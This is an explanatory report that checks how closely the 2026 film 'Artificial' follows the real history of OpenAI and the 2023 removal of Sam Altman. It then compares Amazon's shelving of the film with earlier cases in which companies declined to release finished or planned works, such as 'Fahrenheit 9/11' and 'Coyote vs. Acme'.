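
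The auction also happened in real life. ScreenAnarchy puts Google's price at $44 million, which is correct, while Yorke puts it at $20 million. Both describe a company of two people, but the real one had a third founder, Alex Krizhevsky, who did most of the programming for the image-recognition system that made it valuable. OpenAI did start in Brockman's flat, and Amodei did join from Google within its first year.

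The executive who sees no money in AI is less plausible. Google bought the British AI lab DeepMind for several hundred million dollars in January 2014, so its leaders clearly expected the technology to be worth something. Google could still have had a sceptical manager, and Rich may have wanted one character to represent a large company's slowness.

One Mann's Movies describes a meeting at Google in November 2014 in which Sutskever suggests that AGI might arrive in 30 or 40 years. Hinton calls this "dangerous nonsense" and says AGI is at least 100 years away. The real Hinton was less extreme. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he expected AGI no sooner than 2070, and in 2023 he told The New York Times that he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Rich roughly doubled Hinton's estimate, which creates a sharp disagreement between two people whose views may have been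 fairly close.

The scene also makes Hinton the voice of caution from the beginning, which is odd because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to hurry about its dangers. Hinton became famous for his warnings in 2023, when he left Google and said the technology was advancing much faster than he had expected. The film gives the younger Hinton many of the views he came to hold later.

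According to Adams, the film's Altman gets the whole company to chant **"Feel the AGI!"** around campfires and at parties, and gradually turns it into a cult of himself. OpenAI employees did chant the slogan, but Sutskever was the one known for leading them. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that he had done so at the company's 2022 holiday party. At another gathering, he burned a wooden figure that represented an AI with harmful aims.

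If Adams describes the scenes correctly, this is the film's most important change to real events. The real Sutskever encouraged an almost religious excitement about the technology while also fearing it. Giving the chant to Altman makes Sutskever seem more innocent and Altman more sinister, and it leaves out one of the strangest facts about Sutskever, the man at the centre of the story.

The film's Sutskever is so honest that he puts OpenAI's future at risk. The real Sutskever waited for a board that would remove Altman, and hid his memo from Altman. This wasn't lying, but it took patience and secrecy, which are hard to reconcile with the awkward, transparent man reviewers describe.

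**The reason for the firing.** Wales wrote that Altman puts profit before ethics and safety, which sets him against Sutskever and Murati, and that his colleagues accuse him of lying, manipulation and causing divisions. The account of these accusations is well founded, since they closely resemble the first page of Sutskever's memo. The conflict over profit and safety is much more open to dispute, because WilmerHale's review attributed the firing to lost trust, not to worries about safety.

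The two explanations overlap, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot rely on what he tells it about safety. But the directors never accused Altman of releasing a dangerous product for money. He also held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023, so a desire for control or for the company's success explains his conduct better than a desire for personal profit.

Cheshire emphasised Altman's personal power in the final confrontation with Sutskever and the board. In reality, nearly all of OpenAI's staff also backed Altman and threatened to leave for Microsoft. A confrontation between a few people is much easier to film than hundreds of employees signing a letter, but focusing on Altman alone may give him more credit for his victory than he deserves.

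### What Altman thought of it

Altman had seen the trailer when he discussed the film with Vanity Fair. *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation* (Stern, 2026) summarised the interview on the day of the premiere. Altman did not think the film-makers were trying to be accurate. "They're trying to make a good movie and maybe it will be good", he said. The one thing he expected them to get right was his walk, and both Gohil and Wales praised Garfield for it. Altman also said he once came across the crew outside his home and exchanged waves with Garfield. Garfield disputed this, saying "I've never waved at Sam", according to *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026).

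Altman objected in particular to a scene in which Garfield enters a bunker with guns on the walls. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall", he said. He admitted to a "survivalist mindset" and said that his ranch could operate without outside power or supplies.

The guns and the preparations for disaster come from Altman himself. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to in an emergency. The bunker may well be Rich's invention, and it makes a habit Altman had discussed openly look like a secret.

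## Have corporate owners refused to release finished films before?

Yes, but none of the usual comparisons matches Amazon's decision exactly. Disney stopped its subsidiary Miramax from distributing "Fahrenheit 9/11" in 2004, and Warner Bros. shelved the finished comedy "Coyote vs. Acme" in 2023 to save money. The distributors that declined "The Apprentice", a 2024 drama about Donald Trump, did not own it. Apple parted with the comedian Jon Stewart before he taped the disputed episodes. The evidence of outside pressure or a competing business interest is stronger in the Disney, "Apprentice" and Apple cases than in Amazon's, because it includes named witnesses or a lawyer's letter.

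### Disney and "Fahrenheit 9/11"

Michael Moore's documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11* criticised President George W. Bush's conduct before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and examined his family's business ties to prominent Saudis. Mel Gibson's company, Icon, gave up the project in spring 2003, and Miramax agreed to pay for it. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, vetoed distribution that May, before Moore had made the film. *Paranoia for Fun and Profit* (Epstein, 2005) reports that Miramax had already advanced Moore $6 million, and that a Disney executive confirmed in a letter that Miramax would sell its interest. Miramax's head, Harvey Weinstein, saw a rough cut in April 2004 and asked Eisner to reconsider, but Eisner refused again.

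Eisner said publicly that Disney was "such a nonpartisan company" and did not want to enter a political debate in an election year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Miramax Won’t Distribute Moore’s ‘9/11’*. But Moore's agent, Ari Emanuel, told The New York Times that Eisner had asked him a year earlier not to sell the film to Miramax, and had "definitely indicated there were tax incentives" at stake, as quoted in PBS NewsHour's *Disney Blocks Distribution of Documentary Critical of Bush Administration* (2004). The incentives were for Disney's theme parks and other properties in Florida, where the president's brother Jeb was governor. Eisner called the claim "ridiculous", and the governor's spokeswoman denied any risk of retaliation.

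Emanuel was describing a conversation he had taken part in, but he also represented Moore, who gained from a public row a week before the film's premiere at Cannes. Nobody has given a comparable firsthand account about Amazon. Eisner's explanation fits Disney's earlier conduct. Disney had already kept Miramax from releasing "Kids", a sexually explicit drama about teenagers, and "Dogma", a comedy about the Catholic Church, and neither film had anything to do with Florida taxes. *Michael Moore's salesmanship* (Nason, 2004) quoted Marc Cooper, a left-wing columnist who doubted Moore's complaint because Disney's publishing arm had just brought out a book equally hostile to Bush. Still, a book reaches far fewer people than a film by an Oscar winner, and a company that wants to look neutral usually also wants to stay on good terms with Florida's governor.

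*Fahrenheit 9/11* won the top prize at Cannes on 22 May. Six days later, The Walt Disney Company (2004) announced that Weinstein and his brother Bob had personally bought the film and repaid Miramax's costs, and that any money Disney or Miramax made from it would go to charity. Lions Gate and IFC Films were to open it across the United States on 25 June, according to AMC Networks' *Fahrenheit 9/11 to Open Nationally on June 25th* (2004). The film grossed more than $228 million worldwide, a record for a documentary.

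According to Epstein, Disney still made a net profit of $46 million, which Eisner divided between the company's charitable foundation and Miramax. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement unless Miramax gave its share away. Either way, Disney collected money from a film it would not release under its own name. Amazon could do the same if "Artificial" succeeds and Belloni is right about its deal with Neon.

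### "The Apprentice" and the American distributors

Ali Abbasi's film follows the young Trump as he learns from the lawyer Roy Cohn. In one scene Trump rapes his first wife, Ivana. She made that accusation in a 1990 divorce deposition but later said she had not meant it literally. Trump denied it. The film premiered at Cannes in May 2024, while Trump was running for president. Independent companies made it, so no corporate parent could shelve it, which makes it a better comparison for the refusals by Netflix, Focus and A24 than for Amazon's decision.

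All the major studios and leading specialty labels passed on "The Apprentice", a film about Trump, according to ABC News' *They made a movie about Trump. Then no one would release it*. Dark Horizons' *“Apprentice” Struggles To Land Distributor* cited Puck as reporting that Netflix, Apple and Amazon were not engaging seriously, and that Focus, A24 and Neon were among those apparently not bidding. Neon bought "Artificial" two years later, perhaps because it thought offending Altman was less risky than offending Trump, or perhaps only because it preferred Guadagnino's film.

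Trump's lawyers had sent the makers of *The Apprentice* a letter demanding that they stop distributing and marketing it, and his campaign promised a lawsuit. Michelle Goldberg, a New York Times columnist quoted in TheWrap's *Trump Movie ‘The Apprentice’ May Lack US Distribution Deal*, blamed fear of Trump for the film's difficulty in finding a US distributor. She said that as president he had tried to block the sale of CNN's parent company because he disliked the channel's coverage. She noted that distributors in France, Canada, Germany and Japan had bought the film. The Spectator's *The Trump movie The Apprentice likely isn’t being censored* replied that nobody had shown that fear was the reason, and that the claim rested on Hollywood speculation and on investors who badly wanted to sell.

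The foreign sales don't settle the argument, because a French distributor had less to fear from Trump but also had an audience less tired of hearing about him. American buyers had another reason for caution, since they might have faced lawsuits from both Trump and one of the film's backers. Dan Snyder, a Trump supporter who had invested in the film, wanted to get out, and LaineyGossip wrote that he was threatening to sue the film-makers.

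Briarcliff Entertainment finally released it on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. Briarcliff's head, Tom Ortenberg, had helped release "Fahrenheit 9/11" when he worked at Lionsgate (Coyle, 2024, *A film about Trump's tutelage under Roy Cohn will hit theaters*). The film cost about $16 million and took about $17 million worldwide, only $4 million of it in the United States and Canada. (Schwartz put the budget at $17 million and the takings at $16 million, apparently reversing the figures.) Sebastian Stan and Jeremy Strong, who played Trump and Cohn, received Oscar nominations.

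The film's poor ticket sales support the judgment of any company that turned it down for commercial reasons. But Briarcliff had little money for advertising and only about six weeks to book cinemas, so a larger company might have sold more tickets.

Goldberg warned that more self-censorship would follow if politics kept the film from American audiences. The term fits this case imperfectly, because self-censorship means guessing what a powerful person wants without being asked, and Trump's lawyers had made his demand explicit with a legal threat. Nobody has reported a similar demand from Altman.

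### Apple and Jon Stewart

"The Problem with Jon Stewart", a current affairs programme, began on Apple's streaming service in 2021 and ended in October 2023, weeks before Stewart was to start taping a third season. Goldman reported in *Jon Stewart’s show on Apple is over because of disagreements about China* that Stewart told his staff Apple had given him creative control but had been objecting to guests and subjects, and had concerns about planned episodes on China, Israel and AI. He said he and Apple's executives had agreed to part.

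China provided nearly a fifth of Apple's sales, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had visited the country the week before to promote the company's products and seek government support for its manufacturing. Apple gave no public explanation. In November, the leaders of a congressional committee on competition with China wrote to Cook about the decision, according to *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Seek Info From Apple on Cancellation of Show* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023).

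Stewart repeated part of the story on air in April 2024, when he told Lina Khan that Apple had asked him not to interview her. Khan was then head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. Stewart also said Apple had refused to let him discuss AI (Morris, 2024, *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence*). In an earlier television interview, quoted by Fortune (2024), he said Apple did not want him to say things that "might get me in trouble".

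Stewart's account is strong evidence of what Apple asked of him but weaker evidence of its reasons, which he could only guess at. On air, he wondered why the company was so sensitive. An anonymous source quoted by AppleInsider called the parting amicable. The programme had also criticised Apple itself, so the company did not object to everything that embarrassed it. But criticism of Apple on its own service probably did it little harm, whereas an episode that angered the Chinese government could have harmed it a great deal.

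Stewart never made the third season, so there was nothing to release. He returned to his old programme, "The Daily Show", in February 2024, and interviewed Khan and talked about AI there. Cheng and Loving cited his departure from Apple as a precedent for Amazon's decision. Both companies earn most of their money outside entertainment, but Apple had only planned the season it gave up, whereas Amazon's $40 million film was nearly complete.

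### Warner Bros. and "Coyote vs. Acme"

Warner Bros. announced in November 2023 that it would not release "Coyote vs. Acme", a finished film that had cost about $70 million, in which Wile E. Coyote sues the company whose products keep failing him. It had already discarded "Batgirl", which cost about $90 million, and a Scooby-Doo film. The studio said it was shifting its strategy towards cinema releases, according to NPR's *Warner Bros. shelved ‘Coyote vs. Acme’*. That was a strange reason to abandon this film, which had turned out well enough for the studio to consider putting it in cinemas, according to Cartoon Brew's *Warner Bros. Shelves Fully-Completed ‘Coyote Vs. Acme’ For Tax Write-Off*.

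The usual explanation is money. Hetzner (2023), in *First ‘Batgirl,’ now Roadrunner*, linked the decision to the parent company's $45 billion in debts and liabilities and its wish to record $30 million in losses to reduce its taxes. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $30 million saves $6.3 million, and deducting the film's whole cost would have saved only $14.7 million. Stephen Glaeser, an accounting professor, told NPR that any tax benefit would only soften the loss. The studio would also save the cost of marketing, and it may have expected the film to fail.

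After a public outcry, Warner Bros. let the film-makers behind *Coyote vs. Acme* look for a buyer, but it reportedly rejected offers from Netflix, Amazon and Paramount. Ketchup Entertainment, a small distributor, bought the worldwide rights in early 2025 for about $50 million, far more than the studio could have saved in tax. Coyle (2026) reported in *Warner Bros. axed ‘Coyote vs. Acme’ three years ago* that the film opened in August 2026 with $15.5 million in ticket sales, Ketchup's best opening ever, and that critics and audiences liked it. Rotten Tomatoes gives its US gross as $58.4 million. If cinemas kept half, Ketchup's share would not yet cover the price of the rights, so it also needs income from home viewing and other countries.

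No one has suggested that Warner Bros. was protecting a business partner, and the film had scored very well with test audiences, according to its director, Dave Green. A studio can therefore discard a finished film that audiences like without having an outside interest to protect, so the favourable reports of the "Artificial" test screenings do not prove that Amazon had a hidden motive.

### Sony and "The Social Network"

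Sony's Columbia Pictures released "The Social Network" in October 2010, when Mark Zuckerberg was 26 and running Facebook. The film portrays him as betraying his best friend, and he disputed its account of him. The film cost about $40 million, the same as "Artificial" before adjusting for inflation.

Sony was not among Facebook's known investors, which were mostly venture capital firms such as Accel Partners, along with Microsoft, which had bought 1.6% of the company in 2007. Facebook's 2012 prospectus, which had to name every holder of more than 5%, does not list Sony. Sony could have held a small undisclosed stake, since Facebook was private in 2010, but it would have been far smaller than Amazon's stake in OpenAI.

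Sony had no investment in Facebook and released a harsh film about its founder, which is consistent with the idea that a studio's investments affect which films it releases. But nobody knows what Sony would have done if it had owned part of Facebook, and Facebook was a far smaller company in 2010 than OpenAI is now.

Schwartz recalled that in 1941 the studio RKO released "Citizen Kane", Orson Welles's thinly disguised portrait of the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. Hearst's papers then refused advertisements from any cinema that showed it, and ticket sales suffered. RKO's main business was films, so it had less reason than Amazon to weigh a film against larger business interests.

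### How "Artificial" differs

| Work | Other interest of the company that refused | State of the work | New distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fahrenheit 9/11" | Florida tax breaks (alleged) | Not yet made, then a rough cut | Within two months of the second refusal |
| "The Apprentice" | Relations with a possible president (alleged) | Finished | About three months after the premiere |
| Stewart's third season | Sales in China (alleged) | Planned | None |
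| "Coyote vs. Acme" | None alleged | Finished | More than a year after the studio shelved it |
| "Artificial" | Shares in OpenAI | Nearly finished | 12 days after the news broke |

Amazon is the only one of these companies known to have owned part of the business its film was about. Disney and Apple allegedly feared governments, which had much more power over them than Altman had over Amazon. But Amazon's stake in OpenAI is documented, while the claim that Disney feared for its tax breaks depends largely on Emanuel's word.

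Cheng and Loving wrote that, if the investment did influence Amazon, this would be the first time a studio had abandoned a nearly complete film for such a reason. The other cases in the table are consistent with this claim. Disney had refused to release Moore's film before he made it, so he and Miramax went ahead knowing they would need another distributor. Guadagnino made his film with Amazon's approval and had good reason to expect a release.

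Amazon also moved to sell its film much faster than Warner Bros. did. Amazon began screening the film for buyers before the public knew of its decision, while Warner Bros. looked for a buyer only after people complained, and then turned several buyers down. Warner Bros. acted more like a company that wanted to keep its film unseen, although it had no known reason to fear the subject. Delay is therefore poor evidence that a studio has political or commercial fears, and Amazon's speed is only modest evidence that it had none.

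### Refusals that leave no trace

Each of these disputes became public because someone had already made the work or had a large audience to complain to. A studio that turns down a script usually says nothing, and the writer, who hopes to sell the studio another script, has good reason to keep quiet too. If fear led studios to reject 50 scripts about powerful people and drop one finished film, the public would hear about the film and perhaps one or two of the scripts.

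Disney's first veto stayed out of the news for almost a year. In a letter quoted by History News Network's *Michael Moore and Disney (Part II)*, Moore complained that the company had hoped to keep it quiet. If Miramax had stopped paying in May 2003, Moore might never have finished the film, and few people would have heard of the veto. Errol Morris, another Oscar-winning documentary maker, told Nason that distributors routinely try to avoid political controversy. "The Apprentice" also met resistance long before Cannes. Its producers announced the script in 2018, and Abbasi said that established directors had turned it down as a business risk.

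The known cases therefore cannot show how common self-censorship is. They also make it look less effective than it may be, because most of these works eventually reached an audience. A film that Michael Moore or Luca Guadagnino has already shot can attract another distributor, while a script by an unknown writer may never be made.

The sample can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making fear seem a more common motive than it is. Reporters are more likely to write about a refusal when the subject is powerful and the motive looks suspicious, and film-makers have an incentive to blame fear rather than the quality of their work. Studios reject most scripts for ordinary reasons, and reporters rarely cover those rejections. Even a long list of suspicious refusals would not show what share of all refusals were made out of fear.

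The studios' own records would be better evidence. A researcher could check whether studios bought fewer scripts critical of an industry after their parent companies invested in it, compared with studios whose parents had not. No studio has published such records, and many of the decisions probably happen in unrecorded conversations.
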